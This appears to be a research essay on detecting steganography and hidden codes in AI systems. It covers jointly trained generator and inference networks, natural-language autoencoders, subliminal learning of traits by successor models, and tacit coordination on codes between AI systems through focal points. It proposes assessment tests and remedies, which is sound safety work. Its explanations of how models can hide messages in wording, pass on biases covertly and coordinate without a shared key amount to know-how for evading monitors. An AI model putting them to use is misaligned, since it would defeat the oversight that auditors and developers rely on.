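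Some of this applies to text. The code arose because minimizing the loss required more information than the visible map could hold. A short hypothesis also leaves out most of the detail in the data, while the likelihood rewards any hypothesis from which the inference network can predict the data well. The networks that checked the appearance of the maps did not remove the signal, and an auditor who checks only that hypotheses read naturally may likewise leave a signal in place. Reordering the causes in a hypothesis and swapping words for synonyms is roughly equivalent to saving a map as a JPEG.

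A code is also harder to learn in text than in images. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so training can calculate how each change would affect the loss. Because words are discrete, the generator has to write a variant and receive a score before it can learn that the variant helps. Text also has far less room for a message, since the form of the crop hypothesis holds about 14.5 bits, whereas an image has thousands of pixels that can each vary slightly.

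### Answers that a second AI finds useful

AI alignment researchers anticipated the same problem for text. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, addresses how to train a "reporter" that honestly answers questions about what another network knows. The Center then held a contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses a family of proposals that would reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task, most often guessing the internal state of the network the reporter describes. The hope was that honest answers would be the most useful.

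The Center's first counterexample was "simple steganography". A reporter could pass large amounts of information to the second AI by varying the phrasing and syntax of its answers without changing their meaning. It could also encode information in its choice of answers to questions on which people are unsure. The Center considered such channels "essentially always available" and gave only an honourable mention to proposals that these channels could defeat.

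Other entrants tried to close these channels by stripping answers of everything but their meaning, or allowing only a few possible answers, and by requiring answers to different questions to be consistent. The Center raised a harder counterexample to these proposals, in which the reporter selects one of the possible worlds that a person would consider compatible with the observations, and its selection carries the message. For instance, if nothing else depends on what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can give any answer about it without becoming inconsistent. The Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a network could do this efficiently, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

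The extra assumption is easier to accept for a theory generator, because it normally works by sampling one explanation from many possible ones. The generator also has an incentive to hide messages. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could spend extra time on a question looking for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of its answer. An explanation might do this because it is a good argument, or because its form gives the inference network information that its plain meaning does not. A reward based only on the reduction in uncertainty does not distinguish between these cases.

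*ELK contest submission*, one of the prize-winning entries, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, proposes almost the same layout as the Scientist AI. A reporter turns observations into answers, and a predictor has to rely on those answers. According to the accompanying discussion, simple measures such as an entropy penalty do not solve steganography in general.

### What happened when language models trained together

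*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained together to put a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally, into words. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor uses only that text to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. This setup is closer to the Scientist AI than CycleGAN is, because the verbalizer produces discrete words and learns from scores that depend on the reconstructor.

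Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. To keep the text readable, they first trained both models on ordinary summaries, then penalized the verbalizer for moving far from a reference model. The pair recovered 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after training on the summaries alone, and 60% to 80% after joint training. The texts usually had the right theme but could get details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the source mentioned only his dynasty.

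Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for codes in such pairs. The test stories and market scenes were made by filling slots in a fixed template, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. Dingeto replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative. If the reconstruction got worse, it depended on that claim. Dingeto called false wording a private code when the reconstruction depended on it and only the verbalizer's own partner could use it.

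All five standard training runs developed such codes. In the slots these codes used, the reconstruction depended on the wording more often than the wording was true, by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a slot whose true value the activation could not contain, so the words in that slot could not have described the activation.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the pair's texts. The rate of dependence fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23% for the slots with codes, but the dependence survived for true claims. If the new reconstructor had merely been weaker, the dependence would have been lost in both cases. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased sentences with the slots in a different order, produced the same pattern to within about five points across three runs.

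After Dingeto trained the underlying model to keep the relevant facts easy to read from its activations, new verbalizers stated those facts correctly, and codes no longer developed in any run. Chu and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy, giving CycleGAN an extra image channel to hold the details that a map cannot show. Both ideas suggest that a code is less likely when a model can pass on the information openly.

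These were small models writing template sentences, and a larger pair behaved differently. Dingeto also examined a published verbalizer and reconstructor based on Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the test detected dependence on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. This suggests the score came from the text's general subject, with little sign of a code in the wording.

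Outside readers can also make sense of some jointly trained text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B had to infer facts such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read the verbalizer's texts than when it read the essay. Qwen3-8B had not been trained as the verbalizer's partner, so this information was not private to the pair. But the activations that the verbalizer described came from Qwen3-8B itself, so it is more closely related to the pair than a good sentinel should be.

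The partner's high accuracy is no evidence that a text is a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The right activation could be identified from its text among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better than the texts for identifying what kind of activation each one was. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly confirmed that the cycle worked and did not establish that the descriptions were good.

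### How far the designers' arguments reach

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why their design should not produce theories with hidden agendas, though they say this threat needs more research. Their arguments address theories that contain goals and are weaker against codes hidden in a theory's wording.

One argument is that only one set of probabilities satisfies the training objective exactly, except when a question assumes something impossible. The system therefore cannot choose among equally good outputs, and more computing power brings it closer to the right one. This rules out a code in the wording at the true optimum, but Bengio and colleagues accept that a real network will only approximate that optimum.

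A further difficulty arises when the two networks depend on each other. The generator has a unique target only once its likelihoods are fixed, and in practice the inference network supplies them. In the example with "drought" and "prolonged dry spell", each network was correct given the other at every value of p, so more computing power would not remove the code. The target becomes unique again if something outside the loop fixes the likelihoods, such as simulations that depend only on what a hypothesis means.

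The penalty on longer theories is a stronger argument against elaborate hidden content than against a code in the wording. Adding 10 bits of hidden instructions makes a theory 1,024 times less probable, but the penalty helps against a code in the wording only where one wording happens to be longer. For example, if "prolonged dry spell" took 3 more bits to write than "drought", the penalty would exactly cancel a 3-bit preference for it.

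The penalty can even favour hiding information over stating it. Suppose that stating that a district is in the north would add 10 bits to the hypothesis. Knowing the region saves the inference network at most 1 bit when it predicts the location, so the statement makes the hypothesis at most twice as good at predicting the data but 1,024 times less probable in advance. The generator should therefore leave it out. A wording that hints at the region can save up to the same 1 bit without making the hypothesis longer. The CycleGAN case was similar, because the map had no visible place for the dots on the roof. Developers could reduce the pressure to hide information by excluding details that no hypothesis needs to explain from the data that the likelihood covers.

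Bengio and colleagues also argue that hidden content would make a theory's predictions worse. The inference network never has enough computing power to be exact, so any capacity it spends on something like a long-term plan reduces its accuracy elsewhere. This is a good argument against a complicated code that doesn't improve predictions. But a code that does improve them makes up for the capacity it uses, and some codes use very little. For example, associating one word with the north is much easier than inferring the region from rainfall, soil and crops. Scarce computing power may therefore favour a simple code over honest reasoning.

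The most direct protection comes from another part of the design, where Bengio and colleagues want to separate the probability that a statement is true from the probability of choosing particular words for it. If the system gave every statement one score regardless of wording, the two versions of the crop hypothesis could not differ by 3 bits. But the statements would still be in natural or formal language, and the network that converts ordinary text into statements would have to learn which wordings are equivalent, so an assessor should test whether it has.

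### The substitution test

The assessor can adapt Dingeto's replacement of the reconstructor to a theory generator, though no one has published such a test. The test compares the inference network trained with the generator (the partner) to one trained independently (the sentinel). The order of the steps matters because each one rules out another possible explanation for the result.

1. Stop training both networks and collect a set of hypotheses with the data behind them. Choose questions with known answers. Some should concern information that the hypotheses do not state, such as the region, and others should be ordinary questions that the plain meaning can answer.
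2. Train the sentinel from a different random start, on the same data and questions but only on shuffled hypotheses. It should never see the generator's original wording, because a model can pick up traits from another model's outputs that the outputs do not mention, an effect called subliminal learning. Its estimates must not affect the generator's training, or it becomes a second partner.
3. Make a copy of each test hypothesis with shuffled order and wording. Someone with knowledge of the subject should check that a sample of the copies still means the same as the originals.
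4. Ask both networks the same questions without any hypothesis, with the original and with the shuffled copy.
5. Compare how much accuracy each network loses when the shuffled copy replaces the original.

Suppose both networks identify the region correctly 50% of the time without a hypothesis. The table gives five possible results, with made-up percentages.

| Partner, original | Partner, shuffled | Independent, original | Independent, shuffled | Most likely explanation |
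|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 56% | 56% | A code in the wording that only the partner can read |
| 80% | 80% | 56% | 56% | A more capable partner, or a code in the choice of causes |
| 80% | 56% | 80% | 56% | A pattern in the wording that both networks can read |
| 56% | 50% | 56% | 56% | The partner's dependence on familiar phrasing |
| 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% | No code that helps with this question |

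The steganographic gap is 24 points in both of the first two rows. Shuffling distinguishes them because it removes only a code in the wording. The third row might occur if the generator had learned regional vocabulary from its training data, such as a term that mostly northern farmers use. The term would still carry information beyond its plain meaning, but any reader who knows the vocabulary could understand it.

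Familiar phrasing can also produce the results in the first row. The plain meaning of the hypotheses might be enough for a well-trained reader to reach 80% accuracy. If the independent network had learned less, and the partner had rarely seen "prolonged dry spell", the results would suggest a code where none exists. The ordinary questions give a first indication of the cause, because unfamiliar phrasing should lower the partner's accuracy on those too, whereas a code for the region should affect mainly questions about the region.

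The assessor can better tell the explanations apart by swapping the forms, giving a hypothesis about a northern district the order and terms of a southern hypothesis that names the same causes. If the explanation is familiarity, accuracy should change little, because the partner has seen both forms many times. If it is a code, the partner should often answer "south", and accuracy should fall below 50% if the code outweighs the plain meaning.

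The assessor can also train a copy of the partner further on shuffled hypotheses, then test it on new shuffled ones. If accuracy fell only because the phrasing was unfamiliar, it should climb back towards 80%. If the information was in the form of the hypotheses, accuracy should stay near 56%, because shuffling removed that information.

For the second row, the assessor can give the partner hypotheses about the same data from a separately trained generator. If the partner still beats the independent network by the same margin, it is probably better at reading hypotheses. If its advantage disappears, something in the original generator's choice of causes was helping it. The separately trained generator should be as good as the original at explaining the data, since poor hypotheses would also reduce the partner's accuracy.

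The assessor can look for a code without choosing a question in advance by examining the partner's likelihood estimates. For many pairs of equivalent hypotheses, the assessor records how many bits higher the estimate is for one than for the other, and how this difference varies with the data. A constant difference is only a stylistic bias. If the difference changes with the region, the season or the presence of a test, the partner is responding to wording in a way that could become a code, and the assessor knows which question to ask next. This check takes little compute because it needs no second network, and it can reveal the beginning of the loop before the generator has fully learned to exploit it.

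If the test finds a code, the developers can train the inference network on shuffled hypotheses, which stops it from learning the wording. They can also average the likelihood estimate over several equivalent versions of each hypothesis, which gives every version the same score, so the generator has no reason to prefer one. *Note-Taking Without Hidden Messages* proposes a related penalty on any stretch of text that a separately trained model, or the previous version of the writer, would have been unlikely to produce. Hidden information could then accumulate only if the two models happened to develop the same code. None of these measures would remove a code in the choice of causes, so the developers would still need to test the inference network with hypotheses from another generator.

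## Checking later instances and retrained successors of the generator

A theory generator's old hypotheses could influence its later versions in two ways. A later instance (a new run of the same network with the same weights) could decode a message in an old hypothesis that appears in its input. A successor (a network trained on data that include old hypotheses) could take on some of the old generator's tendencies without decoding anything. An assessor can test a later instance on a single text, but a successor may show inherited tendencies only after training on thousands of texts.

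### The rule against memory between queries

Bengio and colleagues want each query in the 2025 design to start a "fresh instance" of the system. The output should depend only on the current query, and any internal state that builds up while the network processes a long input should reset before the next query. They want this because agents typically keep a persistent state, which stores their goals and their situation in the world. If developers fed the system's outputs and new observations into its next query, it could update its knowledge from call to call and would become an agent.

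The assessor can test this rule by repeating a query. A network that samples should give the same hypothesis for the same query if the random numbers are also the same. The assessor fixes those numbers, runs a query, runs several hundred unrelated ones and then repeats the first. If the hypothesis has changed, something may have carried over between queries. Rounding differences in parallel hardware can also change the hypothesis, so the assessor should first repeat the query with nothing in between.

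The rule cannot stop a query from including an old hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a hidden agent might try to reconstruct a persistent state from the query it receives. They suggest not mentioning the AI in the query, or stipulating that the AI is cut off from the world. Neither measure would keep out a paragraph that an earlier instance wrote about soil salinity.

### How old hypotheses get back in

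A hidden message can reach a later instance most directly through the query. A user may paste in last month's hypothesis and ask for a better one. Parts of the design also pass information between instances this way on purpose. Bengio and colleagues propose running a second instance to judge whether revealing the first one's answer would cause harm, which requires giving the second instance some description of that answer.

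Hidden messages could also reach later versions of the generator, more slowly, through a library of theories. Bengio and colleagues would give the system access to all existing human theories so that it doesn't overlook a good one. Once scientists publish theories that the generator suggested, an updated library will contain those too, possibly word for word.

Information about old hypotheses can also reach later instances and successors through records of experiments. In the proposed research cycle, the system suggests experiments to help decide between its theories, and people run them and add the results to the data. Even a table of results with none of the generator's text carries some information about the hypotheses, because they influenced which experiments people ran. If 16 field trials would be equally informative, the system's choice of which one to suggest can carry 4 bits.

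Anything on these routes can also end up in a successor's training data. A more direct route is through synthetic data and distillation (training one network to imitate another), which Bengio and colleagues suggest using to make narrow scientific systems from a more general one.

### What identical weights supply

A later instance with identical weights has much of what Motwani and colleagues listed as necessary for decoding. It uses the same symbols and has the same habits of wording, including any link between wording and data that training created. It also holds whatever the original memorised, which could serve as a shared key. A one-time pad would be harder to manage, since instances without memory cannot track which parts earlier ones have used.

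The copy doesn't have the original's query, data or random numbers. It was also trained to go from data to text, while decoding requires going from text back to data. In the earlier example, a reader who knew how often the generator writes "drought" for northern and for southern districts could name the region correctly 89% of the time. The weights determine those frequencies, but a copy that reads "drought" does not automatically infer the region. It would have to work out how it would itself have described each kind of district.

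A later instance would also need a reason to try decoding the text. It would have to recognise that a copy wrote the text and suspect that its wording hides a message, but an ordinary sentence about crops gives no sign of either. Recognition is unnecessary if training has already built in a response to the wording, as when two networks learn a code by training together. Without such a response, the two copies would have to guess the same code. Researchers can separately measure how often copies make matching choices.

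### Testing a later instance

If the developers have kept the old weights, the assessor can separate the information in a text from an instance's use of it. The assessor first calculates what an ideal reader could recover. For an archived crop hypothesis, the assessor lists the equivalent forms and computes how probable each one was under the old weights, for samples of northern and southern data sets. The assessor then takes the archived form's share of the total probability of all the equivalent forms, which removes most of the effect of the plain meaning. If the share is 8% for northern data and 1% for southern data, the form favours the north by 8 to 1, which again gives a probability of 89%.

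The assessor then gives the hypothesis to a new instance and asks only which region it concerns. In another trial, the assessor also tells the instance that an earlier instance wrote the text and that the wording may depend on the region. A separately trained generator of the same design serves as sentinel and answers the same questions.

Suppose the calculation allows 89% accuracy, and the new instance reaches 56% without the hint and 80% with it, while the sentinel stays at 56% either way. The text then contains the information, and the instance's weights are enough to extract it, but the instance did not search for it without the hint. That would be poor protection, because one sentence in a future query could supply the hint. If the calculation instead gave 50%, the form would contain no simple clue to the region for any reader, though it could still contain an encrypted message whose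 key changed from query to query.

### How a successor can inherit a trait

A successor trained on the generator's hypotheses can pick up a hidden message without having a key or looking for one. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. They gave a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

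The effect can be large, depending on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with one training method and 3% with another.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its tendency to write sevens is a + b, its preference for cats is b, and both weights start at 0. In the teacher, b has risen to 1, which raises both the tendency and the preference. If a student also starts at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's sevens, training raises both weights equally, because both contribute equally to sevens, and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student's preference for cats is then 0.5, even though the data contained nothing about cats.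 In a model with different connections, where the preference for cats is −b, the same training would have lowered it.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theorem, if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. The reason is visible in a related calculation by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They represent the teacher's trait as a small change, Δ, to the numbers that the model computes internally. To a first approximation, the student's first step points along FΔ, where the matrix F measures how strongly each possible change affects the outputs. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change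 is

Δᵀ F Δ ≥ 0

because F cannot have negative eigenvalues. The first step can therefore be useless to the trait, but it can't point away from it. In the two-weight model, Δ is (0, 1) and FΔ is (1, 1), so the overlap is 1. The theorem gives a condition under which the student moves towards the teacher. It does not prove that students with other starting weights cannot.

In the animal experiments, the teacher differs from the student only by an instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the teacher's lists passed on almost none of its preference. Preferences that steering could not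 produce in the model did not transfer either. This would explain why only some traits transfer.

The theory generator could have a bias, such as naming drought as a cause more often than the evidence warrants. If subliminal learning passed on this bias, a successor trained only on the generator's hypotheses about machine faults might also name drought too often when explaining poor harvests. No single hypothesis about machines would contain anything to decode, so the steganographic gap for each would be zero.

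### Whether the effect is an artefact of one training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a common shortcut. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights W₀ untouched and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

The rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can have, and α controls its size. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists and found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell again at high ranks. When they trained all the weights instead (full fine-tuning), transfer disappeared.

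Nief and colleagues also found that subliminal learning depends heavily on context. They trained one student under the instruction "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." Under the same instruction, 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal contained "wolf", but only 0.9% did when the instruction named Qwen, the model's real name. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

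Feng and colleagues dispute the explanation. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, differs with the rank. Once they tuned it separately for each rank, the rise at low ranks vanished, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. They then produced strong transfer at high ranks by penalising large changes to the weights. Training on more examples had a similar effect, as long as the examples were new. They hypothesise that anything that pushes a student towards a simpler solution helps the trait transfer.

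Both groups agree that full fine-tuning on some tens of thousands of lists transfers little or none of the trait, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. Developers who retrain a generator on a very large archive may still transfer it, because Feng and colleagues report that full fine-tuning does transfer the trait but needs orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small model, using the simplest training algorithm, which Blank and colleagues had concluded does not work for language models.

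The effect and its sensitivity to context therefore still hold up, but the claim that only LoRA can produce the effect does not. Nobody in this dispute trained a successor on a theory generator's hypotheses, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

### Related traits can gain more than the teacher's own

Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can miss much of what the student has acquired. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 cities, animals or colours to love and measured how much more likely the student became to give each of the 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 it was a closely related one. With a teacher that loved vermilion, the student's average log-probability gain was 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and 0.16 for vermilion. A gain of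 10.89 multiplies a probability by about 54,000, while a gain of 0.16 multiplies it by 1.2.

Despite the count of 678, the gains were linked to the teacher's trait, but only loosely. That trait came first in 25% of cases, compared with the one in 30, or 3%, expected if the gains had nothing to do with it. All these pairs started from the same model. The clusters of related traits also appeared when the teachers wrote Python code or solutions to mathematics problems instead of lists. An assessor who suspects a lean towards drought should therefore also count heat, failed irrigation and other causes to do with water.

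### What happens when the base model changes

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through number lists when teacher and student came from different base models, the pre-trained models that further training starts from. Later work by Tang and colleagues qualifies this finding. They used families of small models that differ in only one or two respects, such as their random starting weights or the order of their training data. For each pair of models, they trained many students with different settings, plus control students on lists from a model without the teacher's preference. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

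| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, the same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training texts | 37% | 2.1 |
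| OLMo, different starting weights, same training texts | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. Even so, in both families the effect drops most when the teacher and student are no longer the same model. Among the remaining pairs, the theorem suggests that shared starting weights should matter most. They did in Pythia, but shared training texts mattered slightly more in OLMo. The averages also hide rare large effects. For example, one Pythia student gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order.

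Other evidence suggests why identical models do so much better. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy version as teacher and student. Transfer became much stronger, which suggests that it works through accidental connections in the weights. These connections would be different in a model that started from different random weights.

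But hypotheses are sentences, which can pass on a preference in a way that numbers can't. Feng and colleagues describe work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model answered everyday instructions and a filter removed every answer in which it detected a sign of the teacher's preference. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Later checks found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of it, which people and language models could often spot. If a theory generator's preference survives a change of base model, it may therefore be in the content of the hypotheses, where an auditor has some chance of finding it.

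### Tracing what goes into a successor

Before training anything, the assessor should find out whether the generator's outputs reach its inputs or training data. The developers can record the exact text of each hypothesis and everywhere they sent it, then search new queries, theory libraries and training sets for exact and near matches. The assessor can also put an invented place name into a few test hypotheses. If the name turns up in a later training set, the text got there by a route that nobody recorded. Neither method will detect a hypothesis that a scientist has paraphrased.

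A register of texts is not enough when a successor learns from the old generator's probabilities. Using the same number lists, Chen and colleagues compared training on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word or number with training on only the numbers it wrote. With the full probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's steering vector almost exactly. With only the written numbers, recovery still fell clearly short after tens of thousands of lists, because each number is a noisy sample of those probabilities. Tang and colleagues had the student write all the text while the teacher supplied only probabilities. A few hundred distinct passages gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Much of the transfer came through the probabilities of animal names, which an assessor could inspect, but some remained after the researchers removed those names from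 the training signal.

The choice of training examples also needs to be recorded. Feng and colleagues describe a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that passes on a teacher's preference without using any text from the teacher. From an existing collection of paired answers, it keeps the pairs in which the teacher's instruction most favours the preferred answer. If the old generator or its inference network helps to select the theories for a successor's training set, the selection could pass on a preference even if people wrote every theory.

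### Comparing successors

If old hypotheses enter training, the assessor can train two successors from the same base model, one on the generator's hypotheses and the other on a separately trained model's hypotheses about the same data. Everything else should match, including the number of examples, the rule for selecting them and the training method. The assessor then trains another pair from a different base model.

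A theory generator is easier to score than a model with a favourite animal, because Bayes' rule gives a correct answer to compare its output with. Suppose the assessor simulates harvests for which a perfect generator would name drought in 10% of its hypotheses. With the first base model, the successor trained on the suspect generator's hypotheses names drought in 25% of its own, and the other successor does so in 10%. If both figures are about 10% with the second base model, the bias probably passed through something the old generator and its successor have in common. If the gap is as large with the second base model, the hypotheses themselves probably favour drought in a way that other readers can learn. If instead both successors name drought in 25% with the first base model and in 10% with the second, the bias came from the first base model, not the hypotheses.

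Shuffling the order of the causes before training may not remove an inherited bias. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo. How often a generator uses each term could likewise be enough to pass on a bias. The assessor can test this by having a program choose terms in fixed proportions. A language model is a poor tool for this because it may pass on traits of its own. Blank and colleagues confirmed that subliminal learning also works when the teacher's outputs are paraphrases.

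Testers should give the successor the same standing instructions and page layout as in training, and then different ones. A test that used only the instruction naming Qwen would have missed the change in Nief and colleagues' wolf student. The test should also include open tasks as well as direct questions, because Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests.

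### What a null result leaves open

A single successor that shows no lean is weak evidence when the base model differs. If each training run had an independent 19% chance of showing transfer, as in the Pythia pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order, three runs would all show no transfer 53% of the time. The assessor would need 15 runs to bring that risk below 5%. The Pythia runs used many different training settings, so the chance for any one combination of settings could be higher or lower.

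A null result from 25,000 hypotheses does not carry over to a successor that trains on 25 million, or to one that learns from probabilities. More passes through the data can also reverse the result. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, a preference for peacocks had not transferred to Qwen2.5-7B after two passes, but it had after ten. The assessor should therefore use the developers' training recipe and as much of the archive as they plan to. The test should also pair the actual generator with its actual successor, because Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model pass traits on well but acquire them poorly.

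A successor can inherit something from the generator without behaving differently. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors that had no recognisable meaning, and measurements of the students' internal activations confirmed that they learned those vectors too. An assessor with access to the weights can make the same measurement on a successor, but has to know which direction to look for. A test of a later instance can miss a message by including too little text, because an instance that gets nothing from one old hypothesis might still find a pattern in a thousand of them in a single query.

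## Estimating whether two systems could settle on the same code without a shared key

Two AI systems that have never communicated or trained together could still independently choose the same code. This is most relevant to AI agents from other developers, which don't have the theory generator's weights and haven't trained with it. An assessor can estimate the chance of a match by asking many instances of each system which code they would choose and counting how often the answers agree.

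### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can coordinate without communicating. He asked people where in New York City they would go to meet someone if neither could contact the other. He told Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he designed the exercise to find out whether such coordination was possible. Any place would do as long as both chose it, yet a majority chose Grand Central Station, then the city's most prominent traffic hub. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that both parties choose because it stands out to each of them.

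Standard game theory does not predict which meeting place people will choose. Its solutions are Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Every possible meeting place is an equilibrium, since a person who knows that the other is going to the library should go there too. Likewise, any code works if the sender and receiver both use it, so the theory does not predict which one they will choose.

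Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied such choices in controlled experiments. They distinguished three ways in which an option can stand out:

- It has primary salience if it comes to the player's own mind first.
- It has secondary salience if the player expects it to come to the other player's mind first.
- It has Schelling salience if it seems the obvious choice to people who are looking for a way to coordinate.

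Primary salience matters most for a theory generator that works as intended, because it isn't trying to coordinate with anyone and its word choices reflect only its habits. The other two would matter if the generator contained a hidden agent that tried to work out what a reader would expect.

Two systems share a code only if they link each possible message to the same form. A shared habit, such as usually writing "drought", is not enough. Suppose one of the five word choices in the crop hypothesis carries a single yes or no. Any of the five terms could carry it, and either wording of that term could mean yes, so there are 10 possible codes. If the five terms together carry a five-bit message, there are 5! = 120 ways to assign the bits to the terms and 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign meanings to the wordings, which gives 3,840 codes. Two systems choosing at random would pick the same code 10% of the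 time in the first case and 0.03% of the time in the second.

Salience can raise these figures, but it helps less when the options are mirror images, because nothing obvious favours using "drought" to mean yes rather than no. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) works out when a single focal point exists. Two players who find the same options salient and break ties in the same way always make the same choice. Players who find different options salient may have no choice that suits both. They can still make the same choice if they agree on which options are interchangeable and exactly one option has no equivalent, like a single circle among several identical squares.

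### The coordination index and Schelling sharpness

The coordination index is the probability that two randomly drawn players made the same choice. If n players choose among several options and m_a of them choose option a, the index is

CI = Σ m_a (m_a − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

Suppose an assessor collects 100 plans for a code from separate instances of one model. Fifty plans use code A, 30 use code B and 20 use code C. The index is then

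(50 × 49 + 30 × 29 + 20 × 19) / (100 × 99) = 3,700 / 9,900 = 37%

Squaring the three shares and adding them gives 38%, which is slightly too high because it counts each plan as matching itself. The error is larger in small samples. With 10 plans split 5, 3 and 2, the sum of the squares is still 38%, but only 31% of the pairs of different plans match.

A hundred plans make 4,950 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each plan appears in 99 of them. The standard error in this example is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 4,950 independent pairs.

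Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, call the underlying quantity Schelling sharpness. They give each option a a salience score s(a) and assume that a player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(c × s(a)) / Σ exp(c × s(b))

where the sum runs over all the options b, and c measures how strongly players respond to salience. The Schelling sharpness is the chance that two such players match:

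Sharpness = Σ P(a)²

Suppose three codes have salience scores of 2, 1 and 0. If c is 0, the players ignore salience and match a third of the time. They match 51% of the time if c is 1 and 77% if c is 2. Sharpness therefore depends on the players as well as the options, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Nobody can observe the salience scores directly, so Rippin and colleagues estimate sharpness by sampling plans and computing the coordination index.

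Choosing the same general code may not be enough, because the two systems may also have to agree on its settings, such as how many words carry each part of the message. Suppose the three codes in the example each have three settings, and two plans for the same code match on each setting half the time. If the settings are independent, the chance of a complete match is

0.37 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 5%

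The coordination index applies to two players from the same group. For a generator and an outside agent, the assessor needs the chance that a plan from one matches a plan from the other. If the generator chooses code a with probability p_a and the agent chooses it with probability q_a, this is

Match rate = Σ p_a × q_a

If the generator's shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the agent's are 20%, 30% and 50%, the two systems match 29% of the time. Two instances of either system would match 38% of the time. An assessor who pooled the plans from both systems would get about 34%, because the pool includes matches within each system. To estimate how often the two systems match each other, the assessor should therefore count only pairs with one plan from each.

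### From GPT-4 to mixed groups of people and models

The 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues that listed what senders and receivers must share also provides early evidence. GPT-4, now several generations old, matched a copy of itself about 56% of the time on a simple scheme and about 16% on a complex one. The multiplication above would lead us to expect this drop.

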